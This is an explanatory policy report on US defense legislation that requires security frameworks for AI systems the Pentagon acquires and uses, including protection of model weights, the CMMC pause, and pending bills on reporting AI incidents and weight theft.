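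US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, then make contractors follow it. The covered technology includes a system's weights, source code and training data, and the methods used to build it. That wording appears to cover a lab's own copy of any model the Pentagon buys, which neither the NISPOM rule nor CMMC covers. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information.

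Read literally, the provision would require protection close to that of a classified network for model weights that also serve the public. The Pentagon could avoid that result, because the provision also directs it to weigh security against the harm of slowing AI development and to fit the rules to each task. The provision leaves out labs with no defense business, and probably also the weights of models that the Pentagon has not acquired. It could therefore fail to cover a lab's unreleased model, which a foreign state may want most.

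The section sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?*. The firm adds that CMMC began with a similar provision in the act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalize. The report goes to the defense committees, and the law does not require the department to publish it. In July 2026 Basumallik and colleagues still listed the framework among the provisions to watch. They doubt that the Pentagon will take the risks of theft and tampering seriously, because a January strategy memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth declared that "speed wins".

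Congress also told the department to build the framework on existing programs where feasible, and it named CMMC. Seven months later the department suspended CMMC's second phase. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September officials were reviewing more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a program that relies less on assessments at a single moment. That would suit AI labs, whose systems change constantly. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October. Anyone drafting the AI framework must now either wait for the redesign or build on rules that are about to change.

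A companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It gave the department 180 days to write a security policy and until August 31, 2026, to report on threats and defenses. The policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy is aimed at the systems the department uses, so it would do little to protect the copies a lab keeps.

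The act for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and it also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

A US Senate bill, S. 4656, would cover companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, and the incidents it addresses include the theft or unauthorized copying of model weights. If the final act included a duty to report such incidents, a lab would have to tell the Pentagon when someone stole its commercial weights, which the contractor rules do not now require.
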